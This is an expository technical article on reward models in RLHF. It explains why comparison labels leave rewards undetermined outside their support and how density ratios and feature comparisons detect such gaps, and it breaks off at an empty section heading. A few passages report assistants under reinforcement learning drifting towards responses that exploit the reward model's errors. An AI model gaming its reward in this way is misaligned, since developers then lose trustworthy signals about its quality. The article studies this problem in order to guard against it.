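# Detecting When Deployment Conditions Fall Outside the Support of Reward Training Labels

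## What it means for a case to lie outside the reward labels

A reward model, usually a fine-tuned language model, gives a prompt and a response a single numerical score. Developers train it on judgements from people or experts. Where asking people would cost too much, they use its scores to train an assistant by reinforcement learning, pick the best of several candidate answers, or filter data. Training an assistant this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model learns from a limited labelled sample, the prompts and response pairs that received judgements, but in use it scores many more cases. A deployment sample is a set of those cases that nobody has labelled.

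Deployment cases can differ from labelled ones for ordinary reasons, such as new customers making new kinds of request. They can also differ because reinforcement learning pushes an assistant towards responses that the reward model scores highly, and after enough training those responses may look like nothing the labellers read. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual precaution. Developers collect comparisons on responses from the current family of models, because different models produce different patterns of text.

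The labels give good grounds for the reward model's score in some deployment cases, but in others the score depends only on how the model happens to extrapolate. Telling these cases apart starts with knowing what comparisons can and cannot determine.

### How comparisons train a reward model

A labeller reads a prompt $x$ and two responses, and marks the better one. The mark is relative. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be correct, since both answers on offer may be wrong. To turn such marks into scores, developers take a pretrained language model and add a small linear layer that converts its final internal state into one number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, then links scores to choices:

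$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give each response an even chance. A lead of 1 gives the leader a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average negative log-probability of the choices that labellers made, where $y_i^+$ is the chosen and $y_i^-$ the rejected response in the $i$-th of $n$ pairs:

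$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

A pair that the model ranks correctly by a margin of 2 adds about 0.13 to the sum, and a pair it ranks wrongly by the same margin adds about 2.13.

Only differences in score enter this loss, so adding one constant to every score changes nothing. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the freedom is in fact larger. Any function $b(x)$ of the prompt cancels:

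$$[r(x,y_1)+b(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+b(x)] = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

The labels leave one constant in the reward undetermined for each prompt, so a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is no evidence that the first answer is better. A single cut-off on raw scores across prompts therefore depends on these constants.

Under ideal conditions, comparisons determine every difference in score. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that $\sigma$ is one-to-one, so each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in score, and the differences together determine the scores up to an additive constant. The argument assumes unlimited data, a labeller whose choices follow the formula, and a choice probability for every pair. Real labelled samples fall furthest short of the third assumption.

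Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work out the consequence for a reward that is linear in known features, $r(x,y)=\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$. Here $\phi$ is a list of numbers describing the case and $\theta$ holds one weight per number. The model's prediction for pair $i$ depends on $\theta\cdot d_i$, where $d_i=\phi(x_i,y_i^+)-\phi(x_i,y_i^-)$ is the difference in features within the pair. Their error bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, but it measures the error through the matrix

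$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i d_i^{\top}.$$

If no pair differs along a direction $v$, so that $d_i\cdot v=0$ for all $i$, then $v^{\top}\Sigma v=0$ and the weights $\theta$ and $\theta+v$ fit the labels equally well. In that case, the bound does not limit the error along $v$.

Comparison data must cover the differences between paired responses as well as the individual responses. Suppose that in every labelled pair, either both responses cite sources or neither does. Even with thousands of responses of each kind, the labels do not determine the reward model's weight on citing sources. The gap becomes visible only when the model has to choose between a response that cites sources and one that does not.

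A larger sample does not always solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues show that for any sample size, there are cases where an assistant that always picks the top-scoring response loses at least 0.1 in expected reward. Picking the top score favours responses that are overrated by chance, and such errors are most common where labels are sparse. A variant that lowers the scores of responses poorly represented in the data does well under the same coverage assumption.

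### Support, overlap and the density ratio

Write $z=(x,y)$ for a case, $P$ for the distribution that produced the labelled cases and $Q$ for the distribution of deployment cases. The support of $P$ is the region where $P$ puts probability. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, use the standard formal version:

$$\mathrm{supp}(P)=\{z : P(U)>0 \text{ for every open set } U \text{ containing } z\}.$$

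A point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood around it has a positive probability of containing a labelled case. If there are finitely many possible texts, the support is the set of texts with a positive probability of being labelled.

Overlap is the condition that every region deployment can reach also has positive probability under the labelled distribution:

$$Q(A)>0 \;\Rightarrow\; P(A)>0 \quad\text{for every region } A.$$

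*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) lists the names that other fields use for closely related assumptions: absolute continuity in measure theory, positivity in causal inference, and support overlap in importance sampling. The condition applies in one direction only, so labels on tasks that never come up in deployment do not violate it. Overlap also requires slightly more than the support of $Q$ lying inside the support of $P$. If labelled cases are spread evenly over a square and deployment cases all fall on its diagonal, the diagonal lies inside the support of $P$, but $P$ gives it zero probability, so overlap fails.

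When overlap holds, the density ratio $w(z)=\frac{dQ}{dP}(z)$ exists. It is the number of times more likely a case is under deployment than under the labelled distribution. Statisticians use it to convert averages: for any quantity $g$, such as the reward model's error,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[g(z)] = \mathbb{E}_{P}[w(z)\,g(z)].$$

Where $Q$ puts probability and $P$ puts none, no finite $w$ makes this equation true.

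The conversion also assumes covariate shift, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of the output for a given input stays the same. For reward models, this means that the distribution of cases changes, $Q(z)\neq P(z)$, but the true reward $r^*(z)$ for each case does not. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter that a user trains on a company mailbox and then installs at home, where the mail is different but the same messages count as spam. If the standard for a good answer changed, covariate shift would not hold, and even perfect overlap would not make the old labels right.

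Overlap allows the ratio to be enormous. Strict overlap puts a fixed bound on it, $w(z)\le B$ for every case. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, state the condition in the language of medical and social studies, which compare a treated group with an untreated one. Carried over to reward labels, the recipe is to pool the two samples and let $e(z)$ be the probability that a case with features $z$ came from deployment. Overlap means $0<e(z)<1$, and strict overlap means $\eta\le e(z)\le 1-\eta$ for some fixed $\eta$. If $\pi$ is the share of deployment cases in the pool, Bayes' theorem gives

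$$w(z)=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{e(z)}{1-e(z)}.$$

With equal numbers from each side and $\eta=0.05$, the ratio stays between $1/19$ and $19$, but only the upper limit matters for judging deployment from labels.

Strict overlap is a much stronger condition than it looks. D'Amour and colleagues note that for one normally distributed feature, it holds only if the two distributions are identical. Two normal distributions with different means have the same support, the whole number line, but the ratio of their densities still grows without limit in the tail. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) also finds that unbounded ratios are common. Adding features makes strict overlap harder to satisfy, because it implies that no classifier can tell the two samples apart with accuracy above $1-\eta$, and each new feature gives a classifier more information.

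The quantitative version is more useful for text. A language model that samples from its full range of next words gives every possible string some probability, so hardly any response lies outside the support if the term is read literally. But a string with probability $10^{-30}$ will not appear among 20,000 labels or even 20 billion.

### Why labels leave the reward free outside the support

The central fact has a short proof. Let $S$ be the support of $P$, and let $r$ be any reward function. Pick any function $h$ and define a rival:

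$$r'(z)=\begin{cases} r(z) & z\in S\\ r(z)+h(z) & z\notin S.\end{cases}$$

Both responses in a labelled comparison lie in $S$ with probability one, so $r$ and $r'$ give the pair the same score difference and the same Bradley–Terry probability. The likelihood of the whole labelled sample is therefore the same under both, and no number of labels from $P$ can favour $r$ over $r'$. Now suppose that the support of $Q$ contains a point outside $S$. Because the complement of $S$ is open, a deployment case falls outside $S$ with some probability $\delta>0$. The average deployment reward under $r'$ differs from that under $r$ by the integral of $h$ over this region, which can be any number, depending on $h$.

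If $h$ depended only on the prompt, $r$ and $r'$ would differ by a harmless constant for each prompt. But $h$ may also vary between two responses to the same prompt in a way that makes $r$ and $r'$ rank them in opposite orders.

Chen and Xia prove that, in general, when the new distribution extends beyond the support of the old one, the expected value of a conditional probability defined under the old distribution is arbitrary. This limit remains even with richer labels. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds two labels on single responses to the usual comparisons and proves that these determine both the average reward and its spread, but only on the support of the prompt–response distribution. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that, for an agent acting over many steps, comparisons likewise do not constrain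 the reward on transitions that cannot occur.

With further assumptions, the labels can determine the reward outside $S$. For example, if the true reward is linear in known features and the labelled pairs vary every feature, the labels determine every weight, and therefore the reward everywhere. A neural reward model also makes assumptions implicitly, through its architecture and what it learned in pretraining. These may be good assumptions, but the labels from $P$ cannot be used to check them outside $S$.

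### An example with numbers

Suppose a company trains a reward model for a general assistant on 20,000 labelled comparisons about writing, coding and factual questions. After launch it collects 2,000 deployment cases. In 40 of these (2%), the user asks the assistant to review a legal contract. In variant A, 20 of the labelled comparisons concern contract review. In variant B none do, because the labelling guidelines excluded legal documents. The analysts in variant B see only that the count is zero, which could also happen if the task were merely very rare.

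In variant A, contract review makes up 0.1% of the labels and 2% of deployment, so its estimated density ratio is 20, while the ratio for everything else is about 0.98. In variant B, there are no contract labels, so the ratio for contracts has no finite value. The loss function is nearly the same in both variants, because contract pairs make up only one thousandth of the average that training minimises in variant A.

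Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem either. Suppose the reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly on ordinary tasks and 50% on contracts. Its deployment accuracy is then $0.98\times 80\% + 0.02\times 50\% = 79.4\%$. Even if experts judged a pair of responses for each of the 2,000 deployment prompts, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, which is larger than the 0.6-point drop caused by contracts. The search therefore has to look at regions or single cases.

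### Shift, missing support and reward error

Deployment data can differ in distribution from the reward labels, fall outside the labels' support, or receive wrong rewards, and these three problems are easily confused. If deployment leaves the support, the distributions must differ, because the deployment distribution $Q$ puts probability where the label distribution $P$ puts none. But the distributions can differ without deployment leaving the support, and the reward can be right or wrong in every case.

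The mildest situation is a change only in the proportions of question types. If coding questions rise from 10% of the labels to 40% of deployment, any decent test on a few thousand cases will detect the change. But the 20,000 labeled comparisons still include 2,000 on coding, the density ratio for coding questions is 4, and the reward model needs no repair if it learned those 2,000 well.

Variant B can also turn out well. The labels on other tasks may have taught the reward model to prefer answers that agree with the provided document and to penalize invented details. If that standard also separates good contract reviews from bad ones, the model extrapolates correctly. A detector that flags the 40 contract cases would then be right that they lack support, even though experts would find no mistakes in the scores.

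A reward model can make errors inside the support of its training labels, without any distribution shift. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a model with 8 billion parameters trained on Anthropic Helpful, a set of human comparisons of assistant answers, correctly ranked 72.64% of held-out pairs from the same data. It misranked more than a quarter of them, although they did not differ systematically from the training pairs. Some of these errors come from labeller noise, which no model could predict.

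Bias is the more troubling source of error inside the support. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a public ranking, on quiz and school-maths questions. When the correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. Reward models routinely score questions like these, so the errors plausibly lie inside the support, but this is not proven because the study did not measure how often hedged answers appeared in the training labels.

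Of the three questions, users care about the one on error, and comparing unlabelled cases cannot answer it.

### How much accuracy reward models lose on unfamiliar data

Researchers usually evaluate reward models by pairwise accuracy. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines it as the share of unseen preference pairs in which the chosen response scores higher, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 50% on average.

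Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran an early systematic test in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They separated a shift in prompts (training on summaries of Reddit posts, testing on summaries of news articles) from a shift in responses (the same kind of prompts, answered by a different model). When they trained on one preference data set and tested on five others, ordinary reward models lost accuracy, and the implicit reward inside language models tuned directly on preferences lost more.

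Le and colleagues ran a larger version of this test in 2026. They mainly studied training a strong model on a weaker model's labels, but they also trained strong control models directly on each data set's own labels. These controls show how much accuracy drops from a change of data alone, because each was trained on only one data set and then tested on pairs from the others in its category. The table gives the pairwise accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B controls on three helpfulness data sets.

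| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.34% | 60.98% | 73.50% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.76% | 72.64% | 71.47% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.26% | 64.67% | 77.31% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 18.4 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than on HelpSteer3. Part of that drop reflects the difficulty of Anthropic Helpful, since even a model trained on it reaches only 72.64%. The remaining 11.7 points are the loss from training on different data. Over all 24 such transfers, covering two model families and both helpfulness and harmlessness data, this loss averaged 5.22 points.

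The best of 24 reward models has a pairwise accuracy of 69.97% on *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied user preferences. Like many benchmarks, *RMGAP* lacks a comparison score from a model trained on similar preferences, so it is hard to tell how much of the 30-point shortfall comes from unfamiliar data and how much from difficult pairs.

Even the 5.22-point drop does not measure missing support. Preferred responses average 389 tokens (word pieces) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, so the cases differ, but Le and colleagues did not test whether one set lies outside the support of the other. The labels also differ, because people judged the pairs in both of those sets, while the preferences in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4 ratings. Part of the drop may therefore reflect a change in what counts as the better answer, which would violate the covariate shift assumption and would not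 be fixed by wider coverage.

A model trained on a different data set sometimes outscores the one trained on the data set being tested. On the test pairs of PKU-SafeRLHF, a harmlessness data set, the Llama control trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 89.28%. The control trained on Anthropic Harmless scored 92.64%, and the one trained on RAIL, which is less than a third the size of PKU-SafeRLHF, scored 96.48%.

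## Choosing which samples and features to compare

Le and colleagues could measure the loss from unfamiliar data because they had labels for both the familiar and the unfamiliar data. With an unlabelled deployment sample, analysts can only compare the new cases with the labelled ones. Before running any test, they have to decide what counts as one case, which sample represents the labelled data, and which numbers describe a case. The result depends on these decisions, and a bad one can make a complete lack of overlap look like no change. Collecting more data does not fix this.

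### What counts as one case

A case can be a prompt, a response, a prompt with its response, a pair of responses to one prompt, or a whole conversation. Two samples can match exactly on one of these and have no overlap on another.

Suppose that half the labelled prompts come from children and half from lawyers, and that every child gets a plain answer and every lawyer a technical one. After launch, a faulty setting swaps the styles. Half the prompts still come from children and half the answers are still plain, so testing prompts alone or responses alone won't detect the change, even though no labeller ever judged a technical answer to a child. *RMGAP* has a related design. Each item has four responses in different styles, and for each response a language model writes a prompt that asks for its style. The same four responses appear with each prompt, and the best one depends on the prompt.

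Comparing pairs of responses can reveal a gap that comparing single responses does not. For example, the labels might contain only pairs in which both responses cite sources or neither does, while exactly one response cites sources in every deployment pair. If half of all responses cite sources in both the labels and deployment, a test on single responses won't detect this difference.

Density ratios for pairs also grow quickly. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the ratio for the standard recipe, in which labellers compare two responses from the same model. Let $\pi_1(y\mid x)$ be the probability of response $y$ under that model and $\pi_i(y\mid x)$ its probability under a later version. Then

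$$w(x,y_1,y_2)=\frac{\pi_i(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_2\mid x)}.$$

If each response is 20 times more likely under the later version, the pair is 400 times more likely. The probability of the prompt cancels because the derivation holds the mix of prompts fixed, so the formula would not detect new kinds of request that arrive after a launch.

The ratios for the turns in a conversation multiply in the same way. If each of ten turns is 1.5 times as likely in deployment as in training, given the turns before it, the whole conversation is about 58 times as likely, though no single turn looks unusual.

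A prompt with its response is a sensible default sample, because that is what the reward model scores. Developers who use the scores to choose between answers should also test pairs of answers.

### Which sample stands for the labels

The obvious reference sample is the set of cases that labellers judged. Developers who lack it, for instance because someone else trained the reward model, may use outputs of the starting policy, the assistant as it was before reinforcement learning. In the recipe that Ackermann and colleagues study, these outputs are an exact substitute, because both responses in every labelled pair come from that policy. Developers can also compute the density ratio from the probabilities that the starting and current policies assign to a response, instead of estimating it. Ackermann and colleagues used these ratios to reweight the existing labels and retrain the reward model.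 On a summarisation task and a chatbot task, this produced better assistants than standard training, with no new labels.

Their method formally requires the later model's support to lie inside the starting policy's, which is always true for language models. However, their bound on the retrained model's error is proportional to the largest weight, so meeting this requirement guarantees little when that weight is in the millions.

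Outside this recipe, the starting policy can cover more than the labels do. In variant B of the earlier example, the labelling guidelines excluded legal documents, but the starting policy still answers users' questions about contracts. Compared with its outputs, the 40 contract cases look ordinary and raise no alarm, even though no labeller saw anything like them.

Samples from the starting policy can also cover less than the labelled responses do. If a third of the labelled responses came from another model that favours bulleted lists, and reinforcement learning moves the assistant towards such lists, a comparison with the starting policy flags responses that thousands of labels cover. Treating the starting policy as a substitute for the labelled data can also slow training. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the assistant's word probabilities move away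 from the starting policy's. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, object that this penalty ignores where the reward model has data, so it keeps the assistant near the starting policy even in directions that the labels cover well.

They model the labelled responses directly instead. Their reward model outputs a score and also predicts the next token as it would appear in the reward training data. A response counts as unsupported if it contains any token to which this prediction gives zero probability. Language models never output exactly zero, so in practice the definition needs a cut-off. To test the definition, they collected responses from throughout reinforcement learning and paired them with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. A gold reward model, a stronger model that stands in for human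 judgement, decided which response was better. The trained reward model agreed with it on 75.91% of supported pairs, about the same as on its ordinary test set, but on only 58.10% of unsupported pairs.

That is good evidence that a reference built from the labels picks out the cases where the reward model fails, but it does not show that missing support causes the failures. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so they also tend to come from versions of the assistant that had been exploiting the reward model for longer.

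### Raw text and one-to-one maps

Almost every deployment case looks new when compared as raw text, because raw text keeps every detail. If reinforcement learning makes each token of a 300-token response 5% more likely than under the starting policy, the density ratio of the response is $1.05^{300}$, or about 2.3 million. The cause may be a change of tone that no labeller would care about.

Analysts therefore compare cases in a feature space, where $\phi(z)$ is the numerical representation of case $z$. The effect on the density ratio depends on whether $\phi$ gives different cases different representations.

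If $\phi$ is one-to-one, the ratio does not change. For smooth maps between spaces of the same dimension, each density picks up the same factor, the determinant of the map's Jacobian $J$, and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{q_\phi(\phi(z))}{p_\phi(\phi(z))}=\frac{q(z)/|\det J(z)|}{p(z)/|\det J(z)|}=\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}=w(z).$$

*Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to explain why one method worked poorly in the paper's experiments. The method passes both samples through an invertible neural network before estimating the ratio, but an invertible map cannot bring the two distributions any closer together. For finite sets of texts, the argument is simpler, because $\phi(z)$ occurs exactly as often as $z$.

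### Maps that merge cases

Most useful feature maps send many cases to the same or nearly the same point. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, show that when overlap holds, the ratio between feature distributions is an average of the original ratios:

$$w_\phi(u)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[w(z)\mid \phi(z)=u\big].$$

Averaging the ratios of cases that share the same features can shrink a large ratio but cannot create one, so if no case has a ratio above 5, no point in feature space does either. Similarly, suppose deployment reaches a region $B$ of feature space that has zero probability under the labels. The cases that $\phi$ sends into $B$ then have positive probability in deployment and zero probability under the labels, so overlap fails for the cases themselves.

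If the two feature distributions differ, the distributions of cases differ too, although finite samples can also differ by chance. Finding no difference in the features proves little about the cases. For example, an embedding might give contract reviews and summaries of long documents the same vector, because both prompts contain a long formal text and a short instruction. Comparing embeddings would then miss a shift from one task to the other.

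| | Share of labels | Share of deployment | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A: summaries | 4.9% | 3% | 0.61 |
| Variant A: contracts | 0.1% | 2% | 20 |
| Variant A: merged | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| Variant B: summaries | 5% | 3% | 0.6 |
| Variant B: contracts | 0% | 2% | none |
| Variant B: merged | 5% | 5% | 1 |

If the remaining 95% of cases have not changed, the two feature distributions are identical in both variants. No test on these features could then detect the change, however many cases it used. This includes training a classifier to tell the samples apart and measuring each case's Mahalanobis distance from the labelled ones.

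The merging also makes error bounds unreliable. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) gives a bound on deployment error with a separate term for cases outside the labelled support. This term is the share of such cases multiplied by the worst error rate that any model under consideration could have on them. That error rate cannot be estimated without further assumptions, but it is at most 1, so the term is at most the share, which is 2% in variant B. When the share is measured in the embedding, it is zero, so the term is zero too.

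### When overlap in features is enough

Merging can still be justified if the true reward depends on a case only through its features, so that $r^*(z)=g(\phi(z))$ for some function $g$. Such features are called sufficient. Labels on summaries then provide information about the reward for contracts with the same features, so overlap in $\phi$ is enough. Requiring overlap in raw text would raise alarms over wording that doesn't affect quality. Variant B turns out well if both tasks reward fidelity to the document and the embedding captures it.

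If the features are not sufficient, the covariate shift assumption can hold for the cases but fail for the features. Suppose people prefer the shorter of two summaries 80% of the time but the shorter of two contract reviews only 30% of the time. In variant B, the shorter response is preferred in 80% of the labels in the merged region. In deployment, the rate in that region is $0.6\times 80\%+0.4\times 30\%=60\%$, because two fifths of the cases there are contract reviews. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) shows that the training and deployment rates agree in general only if the map from cases to features is invertible.

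Their clearest example has two features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The features always have opposite signs in labelled cases and the same sign in deployment, so the two supports overlap only at their edges. The correct answer is 1 when the second feature is positive and 0 otherwise. Each feature has the same distribution in both samples, and either one alone predicts every labelled answer correctly. In deployment, a model that uses the second feature makes no errors, while one that learned to use the first is always wrong.

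Suppose the labellers for a reward model only compared short accurate answers with long inaccurate ones. The rules "prefer short" and "prefer accurate" would then fit their choices equally well. Unlabelled deployment data cannot distinguish the two rules, because it contains no judgements. Distinguishing them requires a label that compares a long accurate answer with a short inaccurate one.

The reward model's own hidden states may lack information needed to compare samples. The score is a linear function of the final hidden state, so that state is sufficient for the score, but the analyst needs features sufficient for the true reward. Training on the labels does not encourage a model to preserve distinctions that never affected those labels. Le and colleagues found evidence consistent with this when they trained strong models on a weaker model's labels. Transfer improved when they penalised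 drift from the pretrained model's representation, possibly because fine-tuning had otherwise moved the representation towards features specific to the training data.

A general-purpose embedding avoids that drift, but it was trained for other purposes and may place a correct and an incorrect proof at almost the same point. It is better to compare the samples in several feature spaces, since a real difference in any of them means the cases differ. Features trained to make the two samples look alike are unsuitable, because that training removes the differences the test is meant to detect.

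The distance between feature distributions is a poor guide to support, even when the features are good. Johansson and colleagues constructed one problem in which the labelled cases cover deployment completely and another in which they leave a large part of it uncovered. The maximum mean discrepancy, a common measure of distance between distributions, was smaller in the second problem.

### Importance weighting in a learned feature space

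Jiao and colleagues study how much sufficient features help when overlap does hold, in binary classification under covariate shift. Their method learns features from one set of labelled cases, uses a classifier to estimate the density ratio in that feature space, and then trains a predictor on further labelled cases, weighted by the ratio. Their analysis uses separate data for each stage. Analysts who use hidden states as features should likewise take their reference cases from labels held out of training, since the model may represent the cases it trained on differently from new ones.

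The main theorem bounds the predictor's excess error, the amount by which its loss exceeds the best possible. With equally smooth functions and $n$ cases for each task, the bound shrinks like $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, where $\beta$ measures smoothness and $d$ is the number of learned features. Estimating the ratio from all $p$ raw inputs replaces $d$ with $p$. With $\beta=1$, $d=2$ and $p=20$, and ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data with the learned features and about 4 million times as much with the raw inputs. Both bounds are upper limits on the error, so the real difference may be smaller.

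Averaging the weights also helps when the true ratios are known, because it removes variation unrelated to the answer. In a model where only one input matters, each irrelevant input with a shift of strength $\tau$ (between −1 and 1) multiplies the leading part of the excess error under raw weighting by $1+\tau^2/3$. Ten such inputs with $\tau=0.9$ make it about 11 times as large.

All of this assumes that the features are sufficient and that the ratios stay between two positive constants. The second assumption amounts to strict overlap. If the features are insufficient, the bound gains extra terms, including the average difference between the two samples' label probabilities given the features. In the merged region of variant B, that difference is 20 percentage points, and measuring it requires deployment labels.

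The experiments compare four versions of the method on two simulated data sets, three small tables of real data and a set of object photographs (Office-Caltech). The figures are average accuracy over ten runs.

| Data set | Raw inputs, weights from raw inputs | Learned features, no weights | Learned features, weights from raw inputs | Learned features, weights from features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
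| Circle | 95.70% | 95.21% | 96.40% | 97.02% |
| Moon | 71.72% | 84.82% | 81.55% | 91.08% |
| Blood | 50.62% | 62.99% | 65.98% | 74.42% |
| Breast cancer | 89.06% | 90.63% | 90.63% | 92.19% |
| Haberman | 50.0% | 66.67% | 66.67% | 70.00% |
| Office-Caltech | 36.98% | 66.67% | 67.19% | 68.93% |

Weighting in the learned space beat the next best version on all six, by 0.6 to 8.4 points. On Moon, weights from the raw inputs did worse than no weights.

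The advantage shrank or reversed when the networks started from pretrained weights, as reward models do. With Amazon photographs as the deployment data, Jiao and colleagues report 76.56% for their method and 59.2% for ordinary training when both started from random weights. When both started from pretrained weights, their method reached 85.9% and ordinary training 95.8%, and their method led on only one of the four collections. None of the experiments used language models or preference labels, so the case for applying the method to reward models rests on the theory and on the assumption that the features are sufficient, which unlabelled cases cannot confirm.

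## Estimating density ratios between labelled and deployment data

Jiao and colleagues obtained their weights from a classifier. The same method gives a first estimate of where labels are sparse, using only the labelled sample and an unlabelled deployment sample. The estimates are good where both samples contain many cases. In regions with no labelled cases, which matter most here, they depend mostly on the estimator's settings.

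### From a classifier to a ratio

The analyst pools the two samples, marks each case with its origin, and trains a classifier to predict the mark from the features. Its output $D(z)$ estimates $e(z)$, the probability that a pooled case with these features came from deployment. With $n_L$ labelled and $n_D$ deployment cases, the estimated density ratio is

$$\hat w(z)=\frac{n_L}{n_D}\cdot\frac{D(z)}{1-D(z)}.$$

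The formula follows from minimising the classifier's logistic loss. Near a point $z$, the pool holds deployment cases in proportion to $n_D\,q(z)$ and labelled cases in proportion to $n_L\,p(z)$, where $q$ and $p$ are the deployment and labelled densities. Together they contribute $-n_D\,q\log D-n_L\,p\log(1-D)$ to the loss, which is smallest when $D=n_D\,q/(n_D\,q+n_L\,p)$. Dividing $D$ by $1-D$ gives $n_D\,q/(n_L\,p)$, and multiplying by $n_L/n_D$ leaves $q/p$.

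In the running example, with 20,000 labelled and 2,000 deployment cases, the first factor is 10, so an output of $D=0.9$ means a ratio of 90. A case that is equally common in both samples gets $D=1/11$, or about 0.09. Many classifiers predict "deployment" only when $D$ is above 0.5, which here corresponds to a ratio of 10, so the analyst should use the probabilities, not the predicted classes.

Variant A has 20 labelled comparisons on contract review and 40 deployment cases. A classifier that isolates contracts gives them $D=40/60$, so the estimated density ratio is 20. The counts are small, so the approximate 95% interval is wide, from 12 to 34.

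In variant B the pool has 40 deployment contracts and no labelled ones, so the loss keeps falling as $D$ approaches 1. An output of 0.99 on these cases gives a ratio of 990, and 0.999 gives 9,990. Moving from the first output to the second raises the ratio about tenfold but lowers the average loss over the pool by less than 0.00002. The ratio therefore depends on how long the classifier trained or how strongly the analyst penalised large weights. Anyone who reports a large ratio should also report how many labelled cases lie nearby.

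A classifier that has memorised its training cases gives outputs close to 0 and 1 on them, which makes the estimated ratios too extreme. The usual remedy is cross-fitting, which splits the pool into, say, five parts and scores each part with a classifier trained on the other four. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (Shi, Liu and Zhou, 2026) uses cross-fitting in simulations where the true ratios are known. The average estimated weight on the source samples was between 1.000 and 1.002.

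That average is a useful check because the true ratio averages exactly 1 over the labelled distribution when overlap holds. In variant B, every labelled case has a ratio of 0.98, so the average is 0.98, and the shortfall of 0.02 is the share of deployment that has no support. A calibration error of two percentage points would hide this shortfall, and some estimators remove it by design. In *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, Enabe and Provasi (2026) train a neural network under a hard constraint that the average equal 1. The constraint is correct under their assumption that overlap holds, but in variant B it would raise the ratios of ordinary cases to make up for the missing contracts.

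### Estimators that fit the ratio directly

Two older methods fit a function $\hat w$ without training a classifier. The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) solves

$$\max_{\hat w\ge 0}\ \frac{1}{n_D}\sum_{j\in\text{deployment}}\log\hat w(z_j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{n_L}\sum_{i\in\text{labelled}}\hat w(z_i)=1.$$

This amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the deployment distribution to the reweighted labelled distribution. The KL divergence between the deployment distribution $Q$ and the original labelled distribution $P$, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_Q[\log w(z)]$, is the average log density ratio over deployment cases, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

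Least-squares importance fitting minimises the average squared error of the ratio over labelled cases. The true ratio is unknown, but it drops out when the square is expanded, because $\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\hat w]=\mathbb{E}_Q[\hat w]$:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\hat w-w)^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat w^2]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\hat w]+\text{constant}.$$

We can estimate both remaining averages directly from the samples, and with a suitable choice of functions the minimum has a closed form, so the method is fast.

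Neither method works for variant B. Suppose $\hat w$ takes a separate value $c$ on contracts. No labelled case constrains $c$, so as $c$ increases, the KLIEP objective rises without limit as $0.02\log c$ and the least-squares objective falls without limit as $-0.02\,c$. Analysts normally add a penalty such as $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}c^2$, which makes the least-squares estimate $c=0.02/\lambda$. This estimate is 20 with $\lambda=0.001$, the same as the true ratio in variant A, and 200 with $\lambda=0.0001$.

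### Tests of whether the two samples differ

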